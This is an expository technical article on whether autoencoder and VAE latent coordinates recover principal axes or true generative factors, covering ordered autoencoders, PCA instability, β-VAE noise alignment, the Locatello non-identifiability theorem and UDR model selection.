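To make each coordinate follow a principal axis, training has to treat the coordinates differently from one another. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) gives each coordinate its own penalty weight, $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2 < \dots$. The loss is lowest when the most lightly penalised coordinate represents the direction of greatest variation, the next one represents the second, and so on. Bao and colleagues proved that every local minimum is a global one and that the solution is unique except for the sign of each coordinate,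 provided that no two principal directions have equal variance and the penalties are not too large.

The paper's title includes the word "eventually" because training can be slow to align the axes. Aligning them lowers the loss only slightly. Suppose that the rectangles' widths have a standard deviation of 10 mm and their heights one of 5 mm, and that the two penalty weights are 1 and 2. The lowest possible loss, averaged over the rectangles, is 5.66, with width on the lightly penalised coordinate. If height is on that coordinate instead, the lowest possible loss is 5.84. A model that always draws the average rectangle has a loss of 62.5, so nearly all the improvement comes from finding the right sheet rather than from turning the axes within it.

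Gradient descent therefore finds the subspace quickly but approaches the right rotation slowly, because the loss is almost flat along the way. Bao and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits with 20 coordinates. On artificial data with 1,000 input numbers, models with many coordinates were still not reasonably close to the principal axes after 50,000 passes through the data. Adam, a faster optimiser, helped with small codes but did not solve the problem for large ones. The training loss barely changes while the rotation improves, so someone who stops when the loss curve flattens may keep an arbitrary rotation even though the objective has a nearly unique solution. Bao and colleagues added an explicit rotation to each training step, which reached the principal axes much faster.

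Ordered dropout, usually called nested dropout, instead picks a random cut-off at each training step and sets every coordinate after it to zero (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014, *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*). The decoder must therefore often reconstruct the input from the first coordinate alone, often from the first two, and so on. When only one coordinate is left, the average squared error is 12.5 if it records the width of the rectangles and 31.25 if it follows the 45-degree axis. Rippel and colleagues proved that the best solution for a semi-linear autoencoder trained this way is equivalent to PCA. Bao and colleagues studied a version that averages over the cut-offs instead of drawing them at random, and found that it too converges slowly when the code is large.

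Schreiber and colleagues use a similar sum of reconstructions from the first coordinate, the first two, and so on, and add a penalty on overlap between coordinates. On the three-dimensional cloud, this model found nearly the same axes in every run, all closely matching PCA's. That is much more reliable than two runs in seven, though three coordinates are also the easy case.

### What PCA itself leaves open

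Even PCA does not fix the sign of an axis. A direction and its opposite account for the same variation, so one computation may put wide rectangles at the positive end of a slider and another at the negative end.

Unequal penalties and ordered dropout cannot determine the axes when variances are equal, because they rank directions by how much the data vary along them. If the heights of the rectangles varied as much as the widths, and independently of them, the data would vary equally in every direction in the sheet. *Seven confluence principles* states the general rule that any rotation among components of equal variance gives equally good components.

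Measured variances are almost never exactly equal, so PCA gives definite axes for any one sample, but a new sample can give very different ones. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, drew 25 separate samples from a round two-dimensional cloud, and the resulting axes pointed in all directions. They then calculated how close two variances must be before a simpler model that treats them as equal explains the data better. With 1,000 examples, this happens when the gap is less than 21 per cent of the larger variance. In all but one of the classical datasets they checked, at least one pair of neighbouring components had a gap below the limit.

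The threshold is debatable. Szwagier and Pennec assume bell-shaped data and use a criterion that tends to favour simple models, while the limit is 8.6 per cent for the same number of examples under an older rule from climate research. Under either rule, an axis can be repeatable on one file and still depend on which examples happened to be in it.

### Why a principal axis need not mean anything

PCA ranks directions by variance, but the directions with the most variance may not be the ones a person wants to control. Suppose that wide rectangles also tend to be tall, and that width and height have equal spread. The principal axes are then exactly the two sliders of the rotated model, with overall size first and proportions second. A designer who wants to change width alone needs the model with separate width and height sliders, which PCA does not produce here.

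Human bodies show the same pattern. *Integrating 3D Posture Neutralization with Statistical Shape Modeling for Head-Neck-Shoulder Ergonomic Design* (2026) applies PCA to scans of 200 Chinese adults. The first axis accounts for 68 per cent of the variation in shape. Moving along it from three standard deviations below the average to three above adds 53 mm to head circumference, 171 mm to neck circumference and 187 mm to shoulder width. "Overall size" is a fair name for this axis, but the axis is of little use to someone who needs to enlarge a helmet without changing the collar.

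The study also shows that irrelevant variation can get into the axes. Every scan was first put into the same posture with a model of the neck joints. Without this step, the second, third and fifth axes combined the shape of the head and neck with the bending of the neck. Even with the correction, some axes may not be stable. By Szwagier and Pennec's formula, two variances must differ by about 37 per cent in a sample of 200, but those of the fourth and fifth axes differ by only 26 per cent. The fourth mainly changes the height of the head, while the fifth makes the neck longer and thinner. Another 200 people might well give two axes that each mix these changes.

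The principal axes also depend on the units if the analyst does not standardise the measurements first. With a standard deviation of 10 mm for width and 5 mm for height, width is the first principal axis. If the file records the top and bottom edges in half-millimetres, their values double and the two variances become equal. In quarter-millimetres, height becomes the first axis, even though the rectangles are the same.

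Rotating the axes can sometimes make them easier to interpret. Szwagier and Pennec analysed 31 photographs of one person's face and found the second, third and fourth components blurry and hard to interpret. They treated the three variances as equal, so they could choose new axes within that subspace. The rotated components were much clearer, although the original three together contained the same information.

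Designers of body-modelling software have addressed this problem in other ways. *AVATAR* (2021), an add-on for the 3D program Blender, runs PCA separately on groups of bodies that differ in one chosen attribute, which could be named beforehand, because attributes lose their meaning when PCA is run on all the bodies together. This gives it seven controls. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) has users of a PCA-based body model choose among pictures in a grid, because the model's dimensions have no clear meaning and are hard to use as sliders.

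### Curved changes in nonlinear networks

Many autoencoders with nonlinear layers have the same freedom, because the encoder's last step and the decoder's first step are still matrix multiplications. Those two matrices can absorb $A$ and $A^{-1}$ as before, regardless of the other layers.

The other layers can also change what a latent dimension does without affecting the reconstruction. Suppose that a nonlinear encoder stores the extra width $w$ of a rectangle as before, but stores $h + w^2/20$ in place of the extra height $h$. The decoder subtracts $w^2/20$, so every reconstruction is still perfect. With the second slider at 0, setting the first to 10 gives a rectangle of 60 × 25 mm, and setting it to −10 gives one of 40 × 25 mm. Moving the width slider away from 0 in either direction now also makes the rectangle shorter, though the effect is very small near the middle of the slider's range.

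No matrix can convert the old presets to this code. It would have to map (10, 0) to (10, 5) and (−10, 0) to (−10, 5), but any matrix that maps (10, 0) to (10, 5) also maps (−10, 0) to (−10, −5). Adding a constant does not help, because the average rectangle has the code (0, 0) in both models, so the constant would have to be zero.

*PCAE* (2026) points out that unequal penalties and modified losses recover the principal axes exactly in linear autoencoders but do not extend to nonlinear ones. According to Schreiber and colleagues, one reason is that a flexible decoder can stretch or shrink any coordinate, so a coordinate's variance no longer indicates how much it contributes to the output. They train ordered nonlinear autoencoders, but they prove uniqueness up to sign only for the linear case.

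## Why a variational autoencoder often lines up its axes

The loss of a plain autoencoder, linear or nonlinear, does not favour giving width and height separate coordinates. VAEs often produce such coordinates, although nobody designed them to. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gave the best-known example.

### A β-VAE trained on sprites

The dataset, now known as dSprites, contains 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each image shows one small shape, and the set includes every combination of three shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. The model had ten coordinates and was trained on only the images.

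With $\beta = 4$, traversals showed one coordinate for horizontal position, one for vertical position and one for size. Two more coordinates together encoded rotation, roughly as the cosine and sine of the angle. An angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so a single coordinate cannot represent it without a jump. Higgins and colleagues list no coordinate for shape. With $\beta = 1$, one coordinate followed rotation and each of the others mixed at least two factors.

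To score the models, the researchers took pairs of images that shared one factor and differed at random in the rest. They trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the average difference in each coordinate. The classifier was right 99.2 per cent of the time for the β-VAE, 61.6 per cent for the ordinary VAE and 84.9 per cent for the first ten principal components.

The classifier can combine coordinates, so a high score does not require one coordinate per factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) is stricter. For each factor, it takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about it and measures the difference between those two amounts, as a share of all the information in the factor. An average of 1 means each factor has its own coordinate, and 0 means the top two are always tied. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De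 Vleeschouwer (2026) trained β-VAEs on the same sprites. These models averaged 0.82 on the classifier test but only 0.11 on the MIG. So the 2017 traversals show what a β-VAE can learn, but many runs fall well short of them. Higgins and colleagues themselves wrote that alignment with intuitive factors was very common but not guaranteed.

### How independent noise breaks the symmetry

Rotating the latent space leaves the Gaussian prior unchanged, so the prior cannot explain why the axes line up. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that the VAE's idealised objective is also unchanged when the encoder rotates the code and the decoder undoes the rotation.

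In practice, however, the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, so the noise around a code always forms an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. The "accident" in the title refers to this restriction, which researchers probably adopted because it makes the calculations easy. Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that the restriction aligns the axes, and Rolínek and colleagues worked out how.

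Close to the code of a given input, the decoder is approximately linear. Let $c_j$ be the change in the output when coordinate $j$ rises by one unit, and let $J$ be the matrix with columns $c_1, \dots, c_n$, known as the decoder's Jacobian. The encoder adds noise $\varepsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in coordinate $j$. The noise shifts the output by $J\varepsilon$ and so adds an average squared error of

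$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\varepsilon \rVert^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma_j^2\, \lVert c_j \rVert^2 .$$

This error has no cross terms because the noise is independent in each coordinate. Reducing the noise lowers the error but raises the KL penalty, by roughly $-\log \sigma_j$ for each active coordinate. Holding the KL penalty fixed therefore fixes the product of the $\sigma_j$. With that product fixed, the sum is smallest when all its terms are equal, so a coordinate with twice the effect on the output gets half the noise. The smallest possible error then depends only on the product of the lengths $\lVert c_j \rVert$.

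Rotating the latent axes changes the lengths of the columns, but not the volume of the slanted box whose edges they form. Among boxes of equal volume, the product of the edge lengths is smallest when the edges are perpendicular. The noise error is therefore lowest when the columns are perpendicular, which means each coordinate changes the output in a direction perpendicular to the others.

The rectangles from the previous section show the size of the effect. Suppose widths have a standard deviation of 10 mm and heights one of 5 mm, and measure each slider in standard deviations. One unit of width moves two edges by 5 mm each, so its column has length $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$. The column for height has length 3.5, and the product of the two is 25. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have length 5.6 and the product is 31.25, so the rotated model has 25 per cent more noise error for the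 same KL penalty. If widths and heights varied equally, the product would be the same at every angle, and the noise would not favour any rotation.

To simplify the problem, the general proof holds fixed the error that would remain without noise and assumes that every coordinate is either precise or pure noise. Rolínek and colleagues checked the second simplification on five datasets and found that the simplified KL penalty stayed within 3 per cent of the true one for at least 90 per cent of training.

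### What a larger β costs

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved a stronger result for linear VAEs in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. If the principal variances differ, the best decoder's columns are the principal axes, up to scale, sign and order. Independent noise therefore fixes the rotation that equal weight penalties leave open. The paper also shows that the noise creates no new local optima where training could get stuck, because a small rotation towards orthogonal columns always improves the loss.

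In the best solution, column $j$ has squared length $\lambda_j - s^2$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the data along that axis and $s^2$ is the error variance that the model tolerates in each output number. The reconstruction keeps only a fraction $(\lambda_j - s^2)/\lambda_j$ of an input's deviation from the average. Introducing $\beta$ has the same effect on the best solution as multiplying $s^2$ by $\beta$. For the rectangles, with $s = 1$ mm, this gives:

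| $\beta$ | Extra width kept | Extra height kept | Reconstruction of a 58 × 24 mm rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 57.8 × 24.5 mm |
| 4 | 92% | 68% | 57.4 × 25.9 mm |
| 13 | 74% | 0% | 55.9 × 30.0 mm |

Raising $\beta$ shrinks every feature towards the average, with the strongest effect on those with the least variance. At $\beta = 13$ the height coordinate is inactive and every reconstructed rectangle is 30 mm high.

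The sprites behave similarly. Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model that received the true factors, added adjustable noise to each and drew the image from the result. During training they slowly raised the total information the model could pass on, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.4 bits). At 3.1 nats the model drew a blur in the right place. At 7.3 nats it also got the size right, followed by the shape at 15.4 and the rotation at 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a sprite a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong. Since this model was given the factors already separated, the experiment shows which factors a model drops when it can pass on little information, but not that a VAE will separate them.

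Higgins and colleagues observed the same losses in full β-VAEs. A larger $\beta$ often gave cleaner coordinates but blurrier images, and factors that change few pixels could disappear. Beyond some point, the coordinates mixed factors again because the code could no longer hold them all. Pastrana found that reconstructions of handwritten digits were unrecognisable at $\beta = 20$.

The heavy KL penalty causes these losses, and separate axes may not require them. Burgess and colleagues proposed raising the KL target gradually during training, so that the model can add detail after it has separated the main factors. According to *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), β-VAEs with high MIG scores on the sprites reconstruct badly because they drop coordinates. Models trained under the paper's constraints, which include a penalty on the weights, had both high MIG scores and good reconstructions.

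### From orthogonal effects to true factors

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, extended the argument to nonlinear decoders without holding part of the loss fixed. They studied VAEs that tolerate very little reconstruction error, and proved that the best encoder then approximately inverts the decoder. The quantity that an ordinary VAE maximises, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), becomes

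$$\text{ELBO} \approx \log p(x) - \Big( \sum_{k} \log \lVert c_k \rVert - \log \lvert \det J \rvert \Big).$$

Here $\log p(x)$ measures how well the model fits the input $x$, and rotating the code does not change it. The determinant $\lvert\det J\rvert$ is the volume of the box from the earlier argument. The bracket is zero if the columns of $J$ are orthogonal and positive otherwise, so it penalizes overlapping effects.

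The proof requires as many coordinates as input numbers. For decoders with fewer coordinates, Galperin and Köthe measure the same gap using the volume that the columns span in the larger output space. For the rotated rectangles, the gap is $\log(31.25/25) \approx 0.22$. As long as the noise stays small, a β-VAE multiplies this penalty by $\beta$ but not the reconstruction error, which helps explain why a larger $\beta$ often gives better-aligned coordinates.

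The bracket had appeared earlier in independent mechanism analysis, a theory about recovering the hidden factors that generate data. Its premise is that each factor influences the data in its own way, represented mathematically by orthogonal columns. If the true process has this property, a VAE's tendency toward orthogonal columns should help it find the true factors. Reizinger and colleagues tested this on computer-generated sprites that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In their best model, the correlations between coordinates and true factors ranged from 0.93 to 0.996. They left out shape and rotation, which they considered problematic, and suggest that their success probably depended on choosing data with the right property.

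More recent theory examines how far orthogonality can go. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, starts from an exact condition for the best noise around the code of an input $x$:

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta s^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, J^\top J - (x - g(z))^\top H \,\big].$$

$\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, $I$ is the identity matrix, $g$ is the decoder and $H$ contains its second derivatives. The average is over the noisy codes $z$. An off-diagonal entry of $J^\top J$ measures the overlap between the effects of two coordinates. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, the left side has no off-diagonal entries, so those on the right must cancel on average once the curvature term is included. The condition therefore encourages the columns of $J$ to be orthogonal but doesn't guarantee it at any particular code. It also suggests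 a second role for $\beta$, since larger noise spreads the average over a wider region.

Allen shows that when disentanglement is defined through statistically independent factors, it also requires that the strength of one coordinate's effect not depend on the other coordinates. Even the sprites don't meet this requirement, because turning a large heart changes more pixels than turning a small one.

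Simon and colleagues do not assume that the factors are independent. They prove that orthogonal effects determine the factors, up to reordering and a separate rescaling of each, if every combination of factor values can occur and a further technical condition holds. The position of a ball on a rectangular field shows why the condition on combinations matters. Horizontal and vertical position have orthogonal effects, and every value of one can occur with every value of the other. Distance and direction from the centre also have orthogonal effects, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so this pair fails the condition.

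They tested the theorem with 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible generative networks, on artificial data that met its conditions. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those without an orthogonality penalty failed to recover the factors, while those with one often recovered them almost perfectly.

### Changing the noise and changing the data

If independent noise aligns the axes, letting the noise be correlated across dimensions should undo the alignment. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix on the sprites. Its disentanglement score, a variant of the MIG, was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the standard β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. They also measured how far each decoder was from having orthogonal columns, where 0 is perfect and a random decoder scored 1.86. The standard β-VAE scored 0.76 and the full-covariance version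 1.73. Independent noise therefore does push the columns toward orthogonality, but only part of the way. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, where an ordinary VAE scored 1.59 and a random decoder 2.11.

Simon and colleagues repeated the test with even more flexible noise. They left the rest of the β-VAE unchanged, including the prior, which many researchers had credited with separating the factors. Scores varied widely between individual β-VAEs, but the average MIG over ten seeds fell on both datasets, from 0.107 to 0.044 on the sprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes that vary in six factors, such as wall colour and viewing angle. Independence still seems to help, because two VAE variants that penalise dependence between coordinates had higher average MIG scores than the β-VAE on both datasets.

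Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, changed the images and kept the models the same. They trained β-VAEs several times and picked one run with well-separated factors and one with badly mixed factors. They then trained another network to turn each image's true factors into a faint pattern and add it to the image, making images easier to reconstruct from the mixed code and harder to reconstruct from the separated one. No pixel value changed by more than 0.1 in the sprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D, and the factors behind each image stayed the same. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size.

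The table gives average MIG scores over ten seeds. Each model had exactly as many coordinates as the data had factors.

| Model | Sprites: original | Altered | Random noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| TC-β-VAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
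| Slow-VAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

FactorVAE and TC-β-VAE penalise dependence between coordinates. Slow-VAE and permutation contrastive learning (PCL) also use the order of images in a sequence, but PCL is not a VAE.

On Shapes3D, the faint pattern removed most of the β-VAE's disentanglement, while random noise did no harm. The evidence from the sprites is weaker because random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score to 0.14 and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between sprite images, which noise can hide. Retuning the models on altered Shapes3D images restored some disentanglement, but mainly when the models had fewer active coordinates than the data had factors.

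PCL's scores stayed steady, which shows that the factors could still be recovered from the altered images. PCL's use of sequences cannot fully explain this result, since Slow-VAE used them too and lost most of its score on Shapes3D. However, the altered images are an artificial worst case, built with knowledge of the true factors. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the helpful structure of the original images or the harmful structure of the altered ones.

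*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that VAEs separate factors because the distances between images, as measured by the reconstruction loss, happen to correlate with the factors the dataset's makers chose. It denies that special algorithms or the regularisation term are responsible. That denial goes too far, since changing only the noise lowered the scores on the same images. Both explanations can hold, because the noise aligns the axes with local directions of variance and the reconstruction loss determines what counts as variance.

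### When the axes match human factors

A VAE's coordinates are most likely to match factors people recognize when those factors change the output in orthogonal ways and by different amounts. Thickening an airfoil moves its upper and lower surfaces apart, while adding camber moves both in the same direction. These changes are exactly orthogonal if the outline is given as the heights of matching points on the two surfaces. Thickness and leading-edge radius are not orthogonal, because increasing either one moves the surfaces apart near the nose. This may explain why the Delft model had separate coordinates for thickness and camber but none for the radius alone.

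Position is a less obvious case because moving a round blob sideways changes the image as much as moving it up, so at the centre of the canvas no pair of perpendicular directions is better than another. The distribution of positions can still make some axes better overall. If the blob is equally likely to be anywhere on a square canvas and the code follows a standard Gaussian, the decoder has to compress the outer part of each latent dimension's range into a narrow strip near the edge. At the centre, each dimension moves the blob at a rate of about 40 per cent of the canvas per unit. Two units out along the horizontal dimension, the horizontal rate has dropped to 5 per cent while the vertical rate is still 40. Axes at 45 degrees would have strongly overlapping effects there, so the loss favours horizontal and vertical ones. If the positions formed a round Gaussian cloud instead, every rotation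 would do equally well.

Factors that vary together are harder to separate. If wide rectangles also tend to be tall, a linear VAE learns overall size and proportions, as PCA does. Other factors do not fit on single coordinates. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) examined 130 β-VAEs trained on images that varied in rotation and lighting, with ten seeds for each setting of $\beta$. In the models that ranked highest on an automatic measure of disentanglement, every coordinate changed both rotation and lighting.

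Penalising the decoder can sometimes separate factors that the VAE's noise cannot. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for penalising the absolute values of the entries in the decoder's Jacobian, which favours coordinates that each affect few output numbers. For the rectangles, changing the width moves only the left and right edges and changing the height moves only the top and bottom ones, whereas a change along either 45-degree axis moves all four. With equal variances, the VAE's noise doesn't favour either pair of axes, but such a penalty is about 41 per cent higher for the rotated pair, so it would select width and height. This choice would also depend on how the file describes a rectangle. If the file stored size and proportions directly, the same penalty would favour those instead.

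## The non-identifiability theorem and a test on 12,000 models

The noise in a VAE favours some axes over others, but only because of details of its loss and its data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that the true factors can never be identified from the distribution of the data alone. Its experiments cover more than 12,000 trained models and measure how often six popular methods find those factors anyway.

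### The theorem and its proof

Let $d$ independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ generate the data, with $d > 1$, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. According to the theorem, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ from the set of possible factor values to itself with two properties:

- $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, so $P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u)$ for every $u$;
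- $\partial f_i / \partial u_j \neq 0$ for every $i$ and $j$ at almost every point $u$, so a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

The proof constructs $f$ from simple steps:

$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g .$$

The function $g$ replaces each factor with its rank, the share of cases with a smaller value. The function $h$ replaces each rank with the value at that rank in a standard Gaussian. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians. Their joint distribution is the same in every direction, so multiplying by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) leaves it unchanged. Undoing $h$ and $g$ then restores the original distributions. Neither $g$ nor $h$ mixes the factors, so all the mixing comes from $A$, which must have no zero entries. One infinite family of such matrices is $A = I - 2vv^{\top}$, where $v$ has length 1, its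 first entry is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ with $0 < \alpha < 0.5$, and its other entries are equal to one another.

Suppose that rectangles have widths spread evenly between 40 and 60 mm and, independently, heights spread evenly between 20 and 40 mm. With a rotation by 45 degrees as $A$, one rectangle goes through these steps:

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| True width and height | 58 mm | 24 mm |
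| Rank ($g$) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian value ($h$) | 1.28 | −0.84 |
| After the rotation ($A$) | 0.31 | −1.50 |
| Rank again ($h^{-1}$) | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| New factors ($g^{-1}$) | 52.4 | 21.3 |

One model stores this rectangle as (58, 24) and another as (52.4, 21.3). The second model's decoder undoes $f$ before drawing, so both models draw the same rectangle. Across the collection, the second model's two numbers are independent and cover the same ranges as the true widths and heights. But raising its first number to 58 while holding the second fixed gives a rectangle of 59.5 × 28.8 mm, so changing that number alone changes both width and height.

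The proof converts the factors to Gaussians before rotating them, because rotating them directly can change their distribution. Evenly spread widths and heights, for example, fill a square, and rotating the square moves its corners. The conversion lets the theorem cover every distribution of independent factors that has a density.

A penalty on dependence between coordinates cannot distinguish the two models, because their codes have the same distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, add that even infinite data would not help. Their theorem requires independent factors, but *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* proves a related result without this condition, namely that a model is unidentifiable whenever its prior does not depend on an additional observed variable.

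### An older result on independent components

The theorem has a precedent in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from their mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function can be any function. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen describes their 1999 journal version as showing that the solution is highly non-unique for data without temporal structure.

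The argument implies that any recorded variable can pass as an independent factor, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. For any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, we can construct a function of both that is independent of $x_1$, such as the rank of $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$. Suppose a file records each rectangle's size and width. The rank of a rectangle's width among rectangles of the same size is independent of size, so "size" passes as an independent factor even if width and height generated the data.

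Locatello and colleagues say their main addition is to explicitly construct two codes in which every coordinate of one depends on every coordinate of the other.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about data distributions, but training also depends on the loss and the network. Two models that generate the same data can have different losses, for example because a VAE's independent noise raises the loss more in one of them. A network may also learn one decoder more easily. In the rectangle example, the first model needs only a linear decoder, while the second needs a curved one. Locatello and colleagues write in their 2020 commentary that the theorem does not account for such structure, and that some models may naturally converge to the true factors.

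For a single dimension to have a stable, readable meaning, the training method must favour a small set of solutions, and the data must make those solutions match the true factors. The first condition is enough for stability. If the loss has only one best solution up to order and sign, every fully trained run will give the same coordinates up to order and sign, even if each coordinate mixes width and height. Meaning also requires the second condition, which Zietlow and colleagues targeted by adding faint patterns to the data.

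### How the study scored its models

The study covered six kinds of VAE. Besides the β-VAE, it included AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the amount of information in the code, and FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise dependence between coordinates. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix. Locatello and colleagues trained models with each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 seeds per strength, on seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All models had ten coordinates and the same architecture, optimiser and number of training steps.

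The data sets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and three new versions of dSprites: one with random colours, one with noisy backgrounds, and one with backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*.

The researchers used six disentanglement scores, all of which require the true factors. To see how two of them differ, suppose a collection has equal numbers of four kinds of rectangle, each wide or narrow and tall or short, so width and height each hold one bit of information. For each factor, the MIG compares how much information different coordinates carry about it. Modularity instead takes each coordinate and compares how much information it carries about different factors. With two factors, a coordinate's modularity is $1 - (m_2/m_1)^2$, where $m_1$ is the information it carries about its main factor and $m_2$ is the information it carries about the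 other.

| Coordinates in the code | MIG | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Width; height | 1 | 1 |
| Width; width again; height | 0.5 | 1 |
| Width plus height; height minus width | 0 | 0 |
| A number from 1 to 4 for the four rectangles; an inactive coordinate | 1 | 0 (active coordinate only) |

The last code stores both factors in the same coordinate, which steps through all four rectangles. It still gets a perfect MIG because each factor is stored in only one coordinate. The second code gets perfect modularity even though it stores width twice.

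The other four scores are variations on these ideas. The BetaVAE score is the classifier test from the original β-VAE experiment. The FactorVAE score holds one factor fixed in a batch of 64 images, finds the coordinate that varies least, and measures how reliably that coordinate identifies the fixed factor. DCI Disentanglement is high if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor, and SAP compares the two coordinates that best predict each factor. All six scores test what a coordinate records about an image, but none involves decoding, so they don't test what happens when a user changes the coordinate.

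Across the trained models, all the scores except modularity tended to be correlated, strongly on the sprites and their coloured and *Scream* versions and mildly on the other data sets. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extends the study to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven scores. It traces systematic disagreements between the scores to their definitions of disentanglement and to how they estimate the relations between factors and coordinates.

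### Method, penalty strength and seed

Locatello and colleagues tested how well a model's training choices predict its score. The method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed.

The percentages behind these averages differ widely between data sets. The table averages the published percentages over the six scores, so rows may not add up to exactly 100.

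| Data set | Method | Added by penalty strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites | 34 | 26 | 41 |
| Coloured sprites | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| Noisy sprites | 19 | 13 | 68 |
| *Scream* sprites | 63 | 14 | 24 |
| Shapes3D | 20 | 36 | 44 |
| Cars3D | 25 | 16 | 60 |
| SmallNORB | 65 | 18 | 17 |

The percentages are shares of the variance, so they don't show how far apart the scores were. If nearly all models score the same, the seed can account for most of a very small spread. The shares also depend on the six strengths the researchers chose, and a wider range would have lowered the seed's share. But the researchers do show the distributions of scores on Cars3D, where a model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

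If the score changes after retraining, the relation between coordinates and factors has changed. But two runs can also get the same score with different coordinates, so the seed's effect on the scores understates its effect on the named sliders.

Users had no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, KL divergence, the full VAE objective and the remaining dependence between coordinates showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Labels from another data set helped only a little. Locatello and colleagues picked the setting that scored best with one seed and compared it, under a different seed, with a randomly chosen model. When the data set and score stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent when the score also changed.

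The study also found that penalties on dependence made the noisy codes used in training less correlated, but the encoder's means often became more correlated as the penalty grew. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means. This is a problem because software normally shows the means when a user encodes an example.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one architecture and one code length, and that their data are images, mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors spread evenly over their ranges. Results for airfoils or recordings could be better or worse. Later image experiments by Simon and colleagues and by Galperin and Köthe also showed large differences between seeds.

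### Choosing models by their agreement

Without labels, a user can still compare training runs with one another. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for doing this, called unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR). It assumes that disentangled models are all alike, while entangled models differ from one another.

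The method compares each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds. For every coordinate $a$ of one model and $b$ of the other, it measures how similarly the two respond to the same images, using a rank correlation or a regression. The absolute values form a table $R(a,b)$, so reversed signs do not matter. For each coordinate, UDR then takes the strongest match and weights it by its share of the row or column:

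$$\frac{1}{d_a + d_b}\left[\sum_b \frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_a \frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right].$$

The outer sums include only active coordinates, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the numbers of active coordinates in the two models. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

Suppose two rectangle models both separate width from height, but in a different order and with one sign reversed. Each coordinate perfectly matches exactly one coordinate in the other model, so UDR is 1. If the second model's axes lie at 45 degrees to the first's, and width and height vary equally, all four correlations are 0.71 and UDR is 0.35. If both models' axes lie at 45 degrees to width and height, UDR is 1 again, although every coordinate mixes the two.

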